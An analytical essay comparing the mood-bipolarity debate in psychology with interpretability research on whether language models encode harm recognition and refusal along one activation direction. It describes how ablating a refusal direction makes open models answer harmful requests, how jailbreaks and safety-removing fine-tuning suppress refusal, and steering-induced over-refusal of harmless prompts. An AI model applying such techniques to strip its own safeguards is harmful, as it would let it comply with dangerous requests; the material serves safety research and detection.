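About half the people in each emotional situation did not report both feelings, and Larsen and colleagues accept that most of their data fit the bipolar view. The main objection from defenders of bipolarity, which Moore and Martin (2022) recount in *Taking Stock and Moving Forward*, is that people who reported both may have been recording judgments instead of feelings. A graduate might feel only happy but tick "sad" because leaving friends is sad. People may also switch quickly between the two feelings and report both.

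In the film study, hardly anyone reported feeling both "pleased" and "displeased", either before the film (6%) or after it (8%), although these words mean nearly the same as happy and sad. Larsen and colleagues suggest that people used them to rate the film. That would mean few viewers had a mixed judgment of it, which weakens this objection. If that explanation is wrong, a pair of words very close in meaning to happy and sad behaved like true opposites.

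Larsen and colleagues also considered whether the questions led people to think of reasons to be happy and then reasons to be sad. They answer that people have both kinds of reason on ordinary days, so the questions should have produced many mixed reports on those days too. This answer is not fully convincing, because a graduation gives people fresher and stronger reasons of both kinds. Moore and Martin consider the dispute unresolved and say that settling it will require evidence beyond self-report.

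### Happy and sad at 120 degrees

Rafaeli and Revelle challenged the consensus with a much larger set of ratings. Between 1989 and 1998, 3,896 students rated how well about 70 mood words described them at that moment, from 0 to 3. "Happy" and "sad" correlated at only −0.23. Fifteen other words had a stronger negative correlation with "happy" than "sad" did.

A factor analysis placed the words on a two-dimensional map, where opposites should lie 180° apart. "Happy" and "sad" were 120° apart. The words almost directly opposite "happy" were "sleepy" and "drowsy".

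Most of the "sad" ratings sat near the bottom of the scale, while the "happy" ratings were spread fairly evenly. Russell and Carroll had warned that this kind of truncation distorts the results of factor analysis, so Rafaeli and Revelle tested the method on artificial data whose structure they knew. Each of their 18 data sets had 16, 36 or 72 items spaced evenly around a circle and 200, 800 or 3,200 simulated people. They added random error and rounded the answers to whole numbers. In half of the data sets, they also changed every negative answer to 0, as a unipolar scale does, and made some items more lopsided than others.

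The correct number of dimensions was two, but two conventional rules for choosing it gave five and seven on the truncated data. A third method, Very Simple Structure, gave two in every case. It keeps only the one or two strongest links between each item and the dimensions, then checks how well those links reproduce the correlations. The pattern of correlations across all the items still distinguished pairs at 180° from pairs at 90°. Factor analysis can therefore still work on truncated data if the items cover the whole map and the researcher chooses the number of dimensions well.

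The simulations support the 120° estimate, but another of Rafaeli and Revelle's results is weaker evidence that happiness and sadness are separate. They grouped similar words and used confirmatory factor analysis to remove random error, which gave a correlation of −0.36 between the happy group and the sad group. But the same analysis gave only −0.38 between high and low tension, which are opposites by definition. Something in the data evidently weakened the correlations between opposites in general, and truncation is a likely cause. The students also answered in only one format, so the analysis could not separate the effects of the format from those of the feelings themselves.

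Rafaeli and Revelle then tried to change the two feelings separately. In two experiments, with 164 and 160 students, they showed each student a nine-minute clip: the liberation of Nazi concentration camps, the horror film *Halloween*, grazing animals, or the comedy *Parenthood*. The camp footage and the comedy moved happiness and sadness in opposite directions. *Halloween* did not. These are the average ratings, where 0 is roughly the average for all students in that experiment:

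| | Happy, after grazing animals | Happy, after *Halloween* | Sad, after grazing animals | Sad, after *Halloween* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.16 | −0.28 | −0.33 | −0.32 |
| Second experiment | 0.02 | −0.16 | −0.05 | −0.50 |

*Halloween* lowered happiness without raising sadness in the first experiment, and lowered sadness without raising happiness in the second. These results are consistent with two dimensions, but also with a single axis measured on unipolar scales. On a single axis, someone who moves from mildly happy to neutral becomes less happy while their sadness stays at 0, and the reverse is true for someone who moves from mildly sad to neutral.

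### Structure across people and within one person

Each of those 3,896 students contributed one set of ratings, so the correlation of −0.23 describes how students differ from one another. It need not describe how happiness and sadness move together in any one of them. Suppose three people each rate their feelings at three moments:

| Person | Happiness | Sadness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
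| B | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

Within each person the correlation is −1. Across the three people's averages it is +1, perhaps because C feels everything more strongly or gives higher ratings. Pooling all nine pairs of ratings gives a correlation of +0.8.

Rafaeli, Rogers and Revelle (2007), in *Affective Synchrony*, measured how positive and negative moods vary together within individuals. In five diary studies, participants rated their moods every three waking hours for five days to two weeks. The average correlation was close to 0, but individuals varied widely. Three participants in one study had correlations of −0.81, 0.03 and 0.47. These individual differences were fairly stable, with people's correlations from two separate weeks of that study correlating at 0.65.

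That study measured energy and tension, though, which are not opposites. *The dynamic relationships of affective synchrony to perceptions of situations* (Wilt, Funkhouser and Revelle, 2011) also measured pleasant and unpleasant feelings, by texting participants six times a day for two weeks. In its first study, energy and tension rose together in some of the 42 students, but pleasant and unpleasant feelings were negatively related in every student. In its second study, pleasant and unpleasant feelings were positively related in five of 40 participants. People differ in how far good and bad feelings exclude each other, but it seems uncommon for the two to regularly rise together in the same person.

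The same distinction applies to language models. The models that recognise harm best might also comply most, because better training improves both recognition and helpfulness. Each model could still comply less when it recognises more harm in a request. A correlation across models therefore can't show how any one model represents harm recognition and compliance.

### Five checks for activation directions

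The dispute suggests five checks for deciding whether two properties form one axis or two: choosing true opposites, varying the response format, correcting for measurement error, looking for cases where both properties are high or both are low, and testing whether they have different causes and effects.

In language models, researchers choose true opposites by choosing prompts, and the resulting direction can pick up a third property, as both PANAS scales picked up arousal. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from a search for a direction that separates pleased from annoyed messages in Yoruba. In one model, the direction at the layer where it was most consistent had a cosine of 0.997 with the direction for sentence length, so it measured almost nothing but length. To isolate harm,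 researchers should compare harmful and harmless requests that match in topic, length and wording.

For a model, the response format includes the token and layer a researcher reads from, and whether the model answers yes or no, picks a number or replies freely. A result that appears in only one format may be caused by that format. The choice of prompts can also matter, although it made little difference in *RAS* (2026), which measures model safety with refusal directions. Directions built from five sets of prompts for a Llama model had an average cosine similarity of 0.94.

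Truncation can also affect measurements of language models, because tools that break activations into components usually allow each component only zero or positive values. Two components for opposite ends of one axis would then correlate weakly, just as unipolar ratings of happiness and sadness do. Directions avoid this problem because positions along them can be negative.

### Correcting a cosine for error

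A researcher estimates a direction from a limited number of prompts, so the estimate includes random error. To measure that error, the researcher splits the prompts in half, estimates the direction from each half and takes the cosine between the two estimates. This split-half cosine plays the part that reliability plays for a mood scale. Let s be the squared length of the true direction and q the squared length of the error. Independent errors, like other random directions, are almost perpendicular to each other and to the true direction, so:

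split-half cosine ≈ s / (s + q)

Each estimate has a cosine of about √(s / (s + q)) with the true direction. When a researcher compares two different directions, the errors in both shrink the cosine. Dividing reverses this:

corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(split-half cosine of the first × split-half cosine of the second)

Suppose that a harm direction has a split-half cosine of 0.90 and a refusal direction one of 0.40, and that the cosine between the two is 0.30. The correction gives:

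0.30 / √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50

The estimated angle between the directions falls from 73° to 60°. This assumes that the cosine of 0.30 also comes from directions estimated on half the prompts. Researchers usually compare directions estimated on all the prompts, which contain less error. Said and colleagues therefore first convert each split-half cosine r to 2r/(1 + r). This changes 0.90 and 0.40 to 0.95 and 0.57, and the corrected cosine becomes 0.41.

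For the usual comparison of harmful with harmless prompts, the correction hardly matters. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, used 256 prompts of each kind on a small Qwen model and found split-half cosines of 0.98 to 0.99. Varshney also gives a formula for predicting them:

split-half cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4d / (nρ²))

Here n is the number of prompts in each group, d is the number of dimensions, and ρ is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group along one dimension. With 20 prompts in each group, the formula gives 0.78 at the layer where Varshney found the weakest separation.

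Error matters more for the mixed cases, which are rarer and probably less distinct. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that small random samples of refused harmful and answered harmless prompts gave nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.96 to a reference direction. The direction for refused harmless prompts was less stable. A probe can classify messages better than chance even when its direction is unstable. In one of Said and colleagues' tests on Yoruba, a probe classified 62.5% of messages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, but the split-half cosine at that layer was only 0.10.

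*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same reasoning but does not divide. It compares the cosine between the false-negative and false-positive directions with each direction's split-half cosine, instead of with 1.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two directions are independent, which is false when the directions share prompts. A researcher who uses the mixed cases to separate harm from refusal needs the average of the answered harmful prompts for both directions, adding it in one and subtracting it in the other. Any random error in that average therefore enters the two directions with opposite signs. If the three groups (refused harmful, answered harmful and answered harmless) were the same size and had no real differences, the cosine would be near −0.5 instead of 0. Using different answered harmful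 prompts for each direction solves this problem.

### Mixed cases and separate causes

Larsen and colleagues' control questions suggest an extra check for researchers looking for cases where harm recognition and compliance are both high or both low. A jailbreak prompt may be so unusual that it disturbs every reading, so researchers should check that unrelated opposites, such as formal and informal, do not also look mixed on the same prompts. The model may also switch between recognizing harm and complying during a reply. An average over the whole reply could combine a harm reading at one token with a compliance reading at another, but separate readings for each token would show the switching.

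Testing for different causes means finding prompt changes that move one reading but not the other. Testing for different effects means checking, for instance, whether the harm direction changes the model's answer to "Is this request harmful?" while the refusal direction changes whether it declines. As the *Halloween* results show, a test can fail if the model already answers a harmless prompt every time, because removing the harm reading can't make it refuse less. With prompts that the model refuses about half the time, refusals can either increase or decrease.

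The comparison with people doesn't hold for this last check. A psychologist can't raise someone's sadness by a chosen amount without changing anything else in their mind. Showing them a horror film changes fear, attention and arousal along with mood, and the psychologist then has to ask how they feel. With an open model, a researcher can steer along one direction while keeping the prompt the same, and attribute any consistent difference in the reply to that change. Experiments on models can therefore test causes that psychologists mostly had to infer from correlations. Psychologists do have an easier time naming what they study, because their participants already use the words "happy" and "sad" for their own feelings. A researcher studying a model has to establish that a direction should be called "harm".

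## One direction that turns refusal on and off

The view that harm recognition and compliance share one axis starts with a result from Arditi and colleagues. They built a direction from harmful and harmless prompts but called it the refusal direction. If one direction both separates harmful from harmless prompts and controls whether the model refuses, the model may represent harmfulness and refusal as a single quantity.

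In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the 2024 blog post that preceded their paper, Arditi and colleagues say they first tried to trace refusal through individual parts of the network but gained little insight. They then tried a simpler hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful request switch on one intermediate feature, roughly "should refuse", which then makes the model write a refusal. This is closer to a sequence than to a single axis, because the model has to register something about the request before the feature switches on.

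### How they found the direction

The paper covers 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each one, Arditi and colleagues did the following:

1. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions, from collections such as AdvBench, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions.
2. They recorded the activations at each layer for the tokens that follow the user's instruction. These tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's, so they are the same for every prompt, and they come after the whole request.
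3. They calculated the difference in means at each layer and token. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens would give 160 candidate vectors.
4. They tried the candidates on separate validation prompts and kept the one that worked best. They left out the last layers, where a vector may only reflect the words the model is about to write.

For the blog post, they chose the vector only by how well ablating it stopped refusals, so checking whether it could also cause refusals was a fair test.

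The researchers ablated the chosen direction at every layer and every token, so that no part of the model could use it. To steer the model, they added the vector at every token, but only at the layer it came from.

### What changed, and how they measured it

The harmful test requests were 100 instructions from JailbreakBench, a public set that covers ten categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. Ablation sharply reduced refusals across the models and led them to write unsafe replies. Steering made the models start refusing when they were tested on 100 harmless requests.

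For replies to harmful requests, the search for refusal phrases can disagree with the safety check, which Arditi and colleagues left to a Meta model called Llama Guard 2:

| | Classified as safe | Classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a refusal phrase | An ordinary refusal | An apology or warning followed by harmful content |
| Contains no refusal phrase | Garbled text, a harmless answer, or a refusal in unusual words | Harmful content with no sign of refusal |

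Only the bottom right cell is clear evidence of compliance. A drop in refusal phrases alone could mean that ablation damaged the model's writing, so the rise in unsafe content matters more.

A refusal and a normal answer to a harmless request are both safe, so only the phrase score distinguishes them. The steering result therefore depends on the list of phrases.

Arditi and colleagues found the steering result unsurprising. According to the blog post, Andy Zou and colleagues had already added a direction to the model Vicuna 13B in 2023 and raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Like the direction Arditi and colleagues used, it came from comparing harmful and harmless instructions, but Zou and colleagues named it after harmfulness. It still separated harmful from harmless requests accurately when a jailbreak suffix, a string of text added to the prompt, had lowered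 the refusal rate.

### What "necessary and sufficient" leaves open

The ablation result suggests that the direction is necessary for refusal, but only in the sense that these models mostly stopped refusing these harmful requests once it was removed. Other directions may be necessary too, and Wollschläger and colleagues later found some. The steering result suggests that the direction is sufficient, but only in the sense that adding the vector produced refusals in a model whose other parts were working normally. This does not show that every refusal starts this way.

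Neither result identifies what the vector carries. Suppose that a model recognises harm in its middle layers and that later layers turn this into a refusal. Three different vectors would then pass both of Arditi and colleagues' tests:

| What the vector carries | Ablated from a harmful prompt | Added to a harmless prompt | Does the harm reading change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | The model answers | The model refuses | Yes |
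| Refusal only | The model answers | The model refuses | No |
| Both | The model answers | The model refuses | Yes |

The last column distinguishes a pure refusal vector from the other two, but Arditi and colleagues measured only what the models wrote. In their blog post, they make no claim about what the directions represent. They call them "refusal directions" for convenience and say the directions may represent "harm", "danger" or something people can't interpret.

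The arithmetic of steering makes it likely that the vector carries some harm. The vector r is the harmful average minus the harmless average, so adding it in full to the harmless average gives:

harmless average + r = harmful average

At the layer and token where r was calculated, steering with r moves the average activation for harmless prompts exactly to the average for harmful prompts. The two averages then match in every dimension, including any that represent harm or refusal.

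A vector chosen for its effect on refusal may still represent harm. If the model first recognises harm and then refuses as a result, changing its representation of harm would also affect refusal.

The blog post also visualizes the activations as evidence that refusal is one-dimensional. Arditi and colleagues calculated the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. In the middle and late layers of Gemma 7B, this component alone separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and after a certain layer it matched the difference in means.

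They call this strong evidence, but any two groups that are far enough apart will give the same picture, however many properties differ between them. The two ordinary cases in the toy model would also give it, even though harm and refusal are separate there. The prompts in the picture are also grouped by whether they are harmful, not by whether the model refuses them.

### Why yoga "can be dangerous"

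One of the harmless test prompts asked for the benefits of yoga. With the vector added, the model declined because yoga "can be dangerous". The blog post has similar examples from Gemma 7B. The steered model refused to list five books about machine learning because people can use it for malicious purposes. When asked why gamification matters in education, it called gamification harmful and addictive.

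These replies look like harm judgments, but they don't show whether the vector represents harm or only refusal. If it represents harm, the steered model registers yoga as dangerous, refuses for that reason and then states the reason. If it represents only refusal, the model starts to decline first and then adds a danger that fits the topic. Refusals in its training data presumably cite a danger most of the time, so one is likely to follow "I cannot" whatever the topic.

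In the gamification reply, the model disputed that gamification belongs in education but never declined the request, so its claim of harm is harder to explain as an excuse for an earlier refusal. (A search for phrases like "I'm sorry" could miss this reply.) Still, a vector that favours the general wording of refusals might favour "is not appropriate" as much as "I cannot". Arditi and colleagues picked these examples because they were fun, so the examples don't show how often steered models invent a danger.

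A researcher could test the excuse account without steering by starting the model's refusal with "I cannot list the benefits of yoga because". If the normal model also mentions danger, the excuse does not require a harm vector. A researcher could also steer the model and ask it whether yoga is harmful, so that its answer is a judgment instead of a refusal. Zhao and colleagues ran experiments of this kind and report a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction.

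In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) gave two models harmless questions along with an instruction to refuse every request. Ablating directions found from harmful and harmless prompts did little to stop these refusals, although it worked on refusals of harmful requests. The vector therefore doesn't control all refusals. It seems to represent either harm or a kind of refusal that harm triggers.

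### Directions from better-matched prompts

AdvBench and Alpaca come from different sources, so Arditi and colleagues' direction may also reflect differences in topic and wording.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share a template. They used a language model to replace only the action and its object in harmful instructions from AdvBench, so that a request for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door became one for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan. In a small Qwen model, a direction found from 64 such pairs steered refusal more strongly than one found from unrelated prompts, while random vectors had no effect.

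The comparison somewhat favours the matched direction, because Itai and colleagues tested both directions on new matched pairs. It still suggests that unrelated differences had mixed into the usual direction and weakened it. Matching cannot separate harm from refusal, though, because the two still changed together. Without steering, the model refused every harmful test prompt and few of the harmless ones.

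*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) compares a model's activations before and after alignment training, the stage that teaches it to refuse. It then subtracts the shift for control prompts from the shift for harmful ones, which removes unrelated differences that existed before this training, such as topic. The main direction of what remained had an average cosine similarity with Arditi and colleagues' direction of 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.50 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

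In Gemma and Llama, alignment training thus largely added or strengthened the refusal direction. This is evidence against the direction mainly reflecting topic, but weaker evidence that it carries refusal instead of harm, because the same training could sharpen a model's harm judgments. In Qwen, the angle between the two directions was about 60°, so the difference in means may include more that was present before that training.

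### Models in which one direction is not enough

*Refusal Structure Across Models*, an online write-up of an independent replication, reports that ablating one direction works well in some small models and poorly in others. The author used pairs of prompts that were as similar as possible apart from their intent. An AI judge then scored the replies to 100 harmful prompts as 0, 0.5 or 1 for compliance. These are the average scores for the best single direction in each model, as percentages:

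| Model | Compliance after ablation |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 96% |
| Qwen 1.8B | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% |
| Phi-3 mini | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15% |

Size alone can't explain the failures, because the two smallest Qwen models gave some of the best results. The author suggests that the small Llama models spread refusal over several directions. Ablating four directions together in Llama 3.2 1B raised its score from 21% to 36%. This supports the suggestion, but most refusals remained.

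The replication may have failed partly because it read activations only at the final token of the prompt. Arditi and colleagues report that other tokens after the instruction work better for some models, so a search over all of these tokens might find a stronger direction in Llama 3.2.

Where one direction is enough to control refusal, the choice of direction still matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector from layer 9 scored 80%, but the vectors from the two adjacent layers scored only 10% and 34%. The finding that a single direction controls refusal therefore applies to the best of many candidates.

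Wang and colleagues tested how many directions it takes to control refusal. They used one, two, three or five at a time in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and counted a reply as a success only if it was also coherent. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction worked about as well as several. In Qwen, ablating three or more directions began to make the replies incoherent.

More than one direction controlled refusal. Wang and colleagues subtracted a harmless prompt's activation from a harmful one's for each of 200 pairs, then derived a direction from the differences in three ways. The first was to average them. The second, singular value decomposition, finds the direction that best fits all the differences, which is usually close to the average when they point roughly the same way. The third, principal component analysis, subtracts the average and then finds the direction in which the remaining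 differences vary most, which can be quite different from the average. All three directions controlled refusal in Qwen, but only the first two did in Llama.

A model with several directions that control refusal could still represent harm and refusal on one axis, if each direction changes the same quantity in later layers. The Llama 3.2 results also don't show that harm and refusal are separate, because a model could spread both over the same set of directions. These checks measure how many directions control refusal. Testing whether harm and refusal share one axis requires checking whether the model's representation of harm can change while refusal stays the same.

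### Removing harm or reversing it

All these experiments, except the one that used several directions at once, assume that a single direction captures the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. In *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) used five open chat models to compare the difference in means with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which does not make this assumption.

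INLP trains a linear probe to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and removes the direction that the probe used. It then trains a new probe on what is left and repeats the process, usually until the probes do little better than guessing. Elazar and colleagues used the same method for their amnesic probing. The result is a set of perpendicular directions, w₁ to wₖ, which Rocchetti and Ferrara used in two ways. Nullspace projection removes them all, where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1:

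h′ = h − Σ (ŵᵢ·h) ŵᵢ

Counterfactual flipping moves the activation to the other side instead. In its simplest form it subtracts twice as much:

h′ = h − 2 Σ (ŵᵢ·h) ŵᵢ

If harmful prompts lie at 1 along one of these directions and harmless prompts at −1, projection moves a harmful prompt to 0 and flipping moves it to −1.

Flipping was about as effective at suppressing refusals as ablating the difference in means, but projection was consistently weaker. Projection left activations between the harmful and harmless clusters, while flipping moved them into the opposite cluster. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that models may encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite.

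This resembles the psychologists' distinction between not being happy and being sad, but a single axis can also explain it, without a separate way of encoding absence. Suppose the model refuses any request above −0.2 on that axis. A harmful prompt moved to 0 is still above the cut-off, so the model refuses it, while one moved to −1 is well below.

The same reasoning may explain why ablating one direction worked better than projecting out many. Ablation sets a prompt's value along the direction to 0, which may not lie between the harmful and harmless groups. If harmful prompts average 5 along the difference in means and harmless prompts average 1, ablation moves a harmful prompt past the harmless group. Its effect is then more like flipping than projection, even though its formula removes the direction.

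Rocchetti and Ferrara also found that flipping only the leading INLP directions preserved most of the effect on refusal and left the model's ability to predict ordinary text almost unchanged. The later directions helped probes separate harmful from harmless prompts but apparently had little effect on whether the model refused. Since INLP uses the same two groups of prompts as the difference in means, the leading directions may still combine harm with refusal. Training the probes to separate refused harmful prompts from answered ones would be one way to test this.

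## Reading harm and refusal at two points in the prompt

The main case for two dimensions uses harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, which Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes lacked. Zhao and colleagues collected both kinds of prompts for Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and read the models' activations at two tokens in each prompt.

Zhao and colleagues chose those two positions because of what happened when they removed the chat template, the fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The models refused considerably fewer harmful instructions, although the instructions hadn't changed. So in at least some cases, the refusal seems to form while the model processes the template.

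They therefore compared the model's representations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. The representation at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Both representations can draw on the whole request, so the second has no extra information about what the user wants. Any difference between them comes from the template and what the model computes there.

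Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a harm reading at the first position can affect refusal at the second, but nothing added at the second can change the reading at the first. Steering only the template tokens will therefore leave the earlier harm reading unchanged in any case, and that result cannot show whether harm and refusal are separate.

### Where the mixed cases fall

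To place the mixed cases, Zhao and colleagues compared each one with the averages of the two ordinary groups. One of their scores uses cosine similarity:

s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

A positive score means that the activation h looks more like a refused harmful prompt. The mixed cases changed sides between the two tokens:

| Mixed case | At the last token of the instruction | At the last token of the prompt |
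|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to answered harmless |
| Harmless, refused | Closer to answered harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

Prompts group by harm at the first of the two tokens and by whether the model refuses at the second. All the prompts were plain requests without jailbreak wording, so strange formatting can't explain the result. Zhao and colleagues also tested the other template tokens and the tokens just before the end of the instruction. The last token of the instruction was the only one where both mixed cases grouped by harm in every model.

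Harmful prompts could still group together because of their wording rather than their harmfulness. If the answered harmful prompts come from the same collections as the refused ones, they will share topics and phrasing. A LessWrong post, *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, warns that differences between datasets can allow a direction to separate harmful from harmless prompts well, even in a model that has not begun training.

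The scores at the two tokens also differ on jailbreak prompts. Zhao and colleagues treat the score at the first token as the model's belief about harm and the score at the second as its belief about refusal. For jailbreaks, the refusal score was negative overall, but the harm score stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. Those jailbreaks apparently prevent refusal without preventing the model from recognizing harm.

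### How one drifting quantity could give the same pattern

Zhao and colleagues themselves raise the counterargument that the second token might also encode harm, with the model misclassifying the mixed cases by that point. It would then answer some harmful requests because it had come to classify them as harmless.

Sorting prompts by behaviour makes it easy to find cases where a model classifies a request correctly at one token and wrongly a few tokens later. Suppose a model uses a single quantity for both harm and refusal. At the first of these tokens, the quantity is normally distributed around 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Processing the template then changes it by a random amount with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses if the result is above 0.

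This model answers about 19% of harmful prompts. Their average at the second token is −0.61, and their average at the first follows from the share of the variance that was already present there:

1 + (0.25 / 1.25) × (−0.61 − 1) ≈ 0.68

The same calculation for the other groups gives these averages:

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 1.07 | 1.37 |
| Harmful, answered | 0.68 | −0.61 |
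| Harmless, refused | −0.68 | 0.61 |
| Harmless, answered | −1.07 | −1.37 |

At the first token, the mixed cases are closer to the group that matches their harm, and at the second they are closer to the group that matches their behaviour. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern, and here a single quantity produces it. The prompts that the model answers wrongly are mostly those whose reading happened to change a lot between the two tokens, so the later reading has to match the behaviour.

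The clusters therefore can't show whether the template changes the model's judgment of harm or only its decision to refuse. Zhao and colleagues used steering to find out.

### The reply inversion test

They computed a harmfulness direction as a difference in means at the first of the two token positions and took a refusal direction from the second. Adding either direction made all three models refuse harmless instructions, so a researcher can't tell from these refusals which direction changed how the model represents the request's harmfulness.

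The reply inversion test separates the effects by asking a question to which the harmful answer is affirmative. As Zhao and colleagues set it out in their slides, it works like this:

1. The prompt says what the user wants, such as to make a cake, and then asks: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'."
2. Without steering, the model answers "No" for the cake and "Certainly" for a bomb.
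3. The researchers add the harmfulness direction to the cake prompt, and the answer changes to "Certainly".
4. They add the refusal direction to the cake prompt instead, and the answer generally stays "No".
5. For the bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changes "Certainly" to "No". Adding the refusal direction also changes it to "No".

The harmfulness direction makes the model refuse when the user makes a request and answer "Certainly" when the user asks about harm. A vector that only favoured refusal words or only favoured agreement would not produce both results. A change in how harmful the model takes the request to be would explain both.

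Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction mostly elicits refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harm. If so, strengthening the harm judgment makes refusal more likely, but inducing refusal does not change the harm judgment, as expected if harm recognition comes first and leads to refusal.

### What the answer "No" can hide

In this test "No" means that the request is harmless, but models also use the word to refuse. A LessWrong reader noticed that the chart for this test plots a "refusal rate" and asked whether answering "No" is really a refusal. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the chart shows how often the model said "No". The reader thought this might weaken the claim that the direction controls refusal, but that the test still showed a difference between the two directions.

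The double meaning also weakens the conclusion that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment unchanged. Let j be the model's judgment of harm, positive for harmful, and let w be any extra push towards the word "No". Suppose that the model says "Certainly" when j − w is above 0 and "No" when it is below. Now take a refusal vector that adds 3 to the judgment and 6 to the push:

| Prompt | j | w | j − w | Answer |
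|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | −2 | 0 | −2 | No |
| Cake, with the refusal vector | 1 | 6 | −5 | No |
| Bomb | 2 | 0 | 2 | Certainly |
| Bomb, with the refusal vector | 5 | 6 | −1 | No |

All four answers match the slides, yet the vector has changed the model's judgment of the cake from harmless to harmful. The stronger push towards "No" has hidden this change. The bomb example shows that such a push exists and can be strong, because a model that has become more inclined to refuse a bomb request is unlikely to have started judging it harmless.

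Zhao and colleagues accept that the refusal direction may work in this shallow way, so the test can't establish that it carries no information about harm. The test does give good evidence that the two directions differ, since the harm direction pushes the answer towards "Certainly" and the refusal direction pushes it towards "No". If they were the same vector, adding the refusal direction to the bomb prompt would have kept the answer at "Certainly".

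Changing the response format would help, as it did in the dispute over moods. The model could answer "red" for harmful and "blue" for harmless, with the colours swapped in half of the prompts. A direction that favours refusal words should then favour neither colour, so any consistent change would have to come from the model's judgment of harm. The reader also asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No". Zhao and colleagues expected that the steered model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer something like "No".

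### Comparing directions from different tokens

Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. This is weaker evidence that the two are separate than it looks, because the directions come from different tokens. A model could represent the same property with different vectors at different positions, in which case the cosine would be low even if both directions represented harm.

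Chua and colleagues made measurements for another purpose that provide a way to check this. Besides the two directions from the prompt, they computed a harm direction and a refusal direction from the first 32 tokens of the reply. The harm direction is the average for harmful replies minus the average for harmless ones. The refusal direction is the average for refusals minus the average for harmful replies. To get the harmful replies, they ablated the refusal direction so that the model answered requests it would normally refuse.

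These are the cosines for Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Directions compared | Layer 12 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the prompt and harm in the reply | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Refusal in the prompt and refusal in the reply | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Harm and refusal, both in the reply | 0.42 | 0.69 |

When the harm and refusal directions came from different tokens in the prompt, the cosine between them was between 0.05 and 0.17 across most layers. At layer 12, two directions that both represent refusal have a cosine no higher than that. A cosine of 0.1 between directions from different positions is therefore weak evidence that they represent different properties, at least in this model.

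The cosine between the harm and refusal directions was much higher when Chua and colleagues read both from the same tokens. Both directions use the average for harmful replies, with opposite signs, so random error in that average lowers the cosine, and the true overlap may be higher still. They describe Qwen's directions in the reply as closer to a single axis than Llama's. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same comparison gave a cosine of 0.45 at layer 12 and 0.27 at layer 27.

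They also repeated the analysis on Mistral 7B, Phi-3 14B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model, they used the layer that best combined different directions for harm and refusal with consistency in each direction from the prompt to the reply. Harm and refusal separated in the reply in all five model families. In the prompt, the separation was clearest in Llama and Gemma and weakest in Mistral and Qwen. That ranking is hard to reconcile with the very low cosines they report for Qwen's prompts.

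The choice of prompts can lower the cosine too. An early analysis for *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) also found a cosine of about 0.1, which was interpreted as a sign that refusal depends on something separate from harm. That interpretation was retracted after a later experiment varied harm and alarming words independently. The experiment showed that refusals of harmless prompts with alarming words had made the directions look more separate than they were.

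### A detector built on the harm reading

If a model still represents a prompt as harmful when a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing, a detector could use that signal. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, which checks whether the activation at the last token of the instruction is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a model Meta trained to classify unsafe content. On prompts that had used persuasion to get Qwen2 to answer harmful requests, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 17.8%. That was one of Latent Guard's best results, and across jailbreak types they describe it as comparable to Llama Guard and sometimes better.

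All the persuasion prompts were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Ruling out indiscriminate flagging requires results on harmless prompts, and Latent Guard also did particularly well on harmless requests that the models had refused. But as evidence about the model's structure, its success has the same weakness as the clusters it relies on, because the single drifting quantity described above would also give mostly correct readings at the first token.

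Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, as someone trying to remove a model's safeguards might. The models began to comply, but their harm readings changed very little. This suggests that training can make a model comply with harmful instructions without changing whether it recognises the harm. The stability of the harm reading also makes a detector based on it harder to disable.

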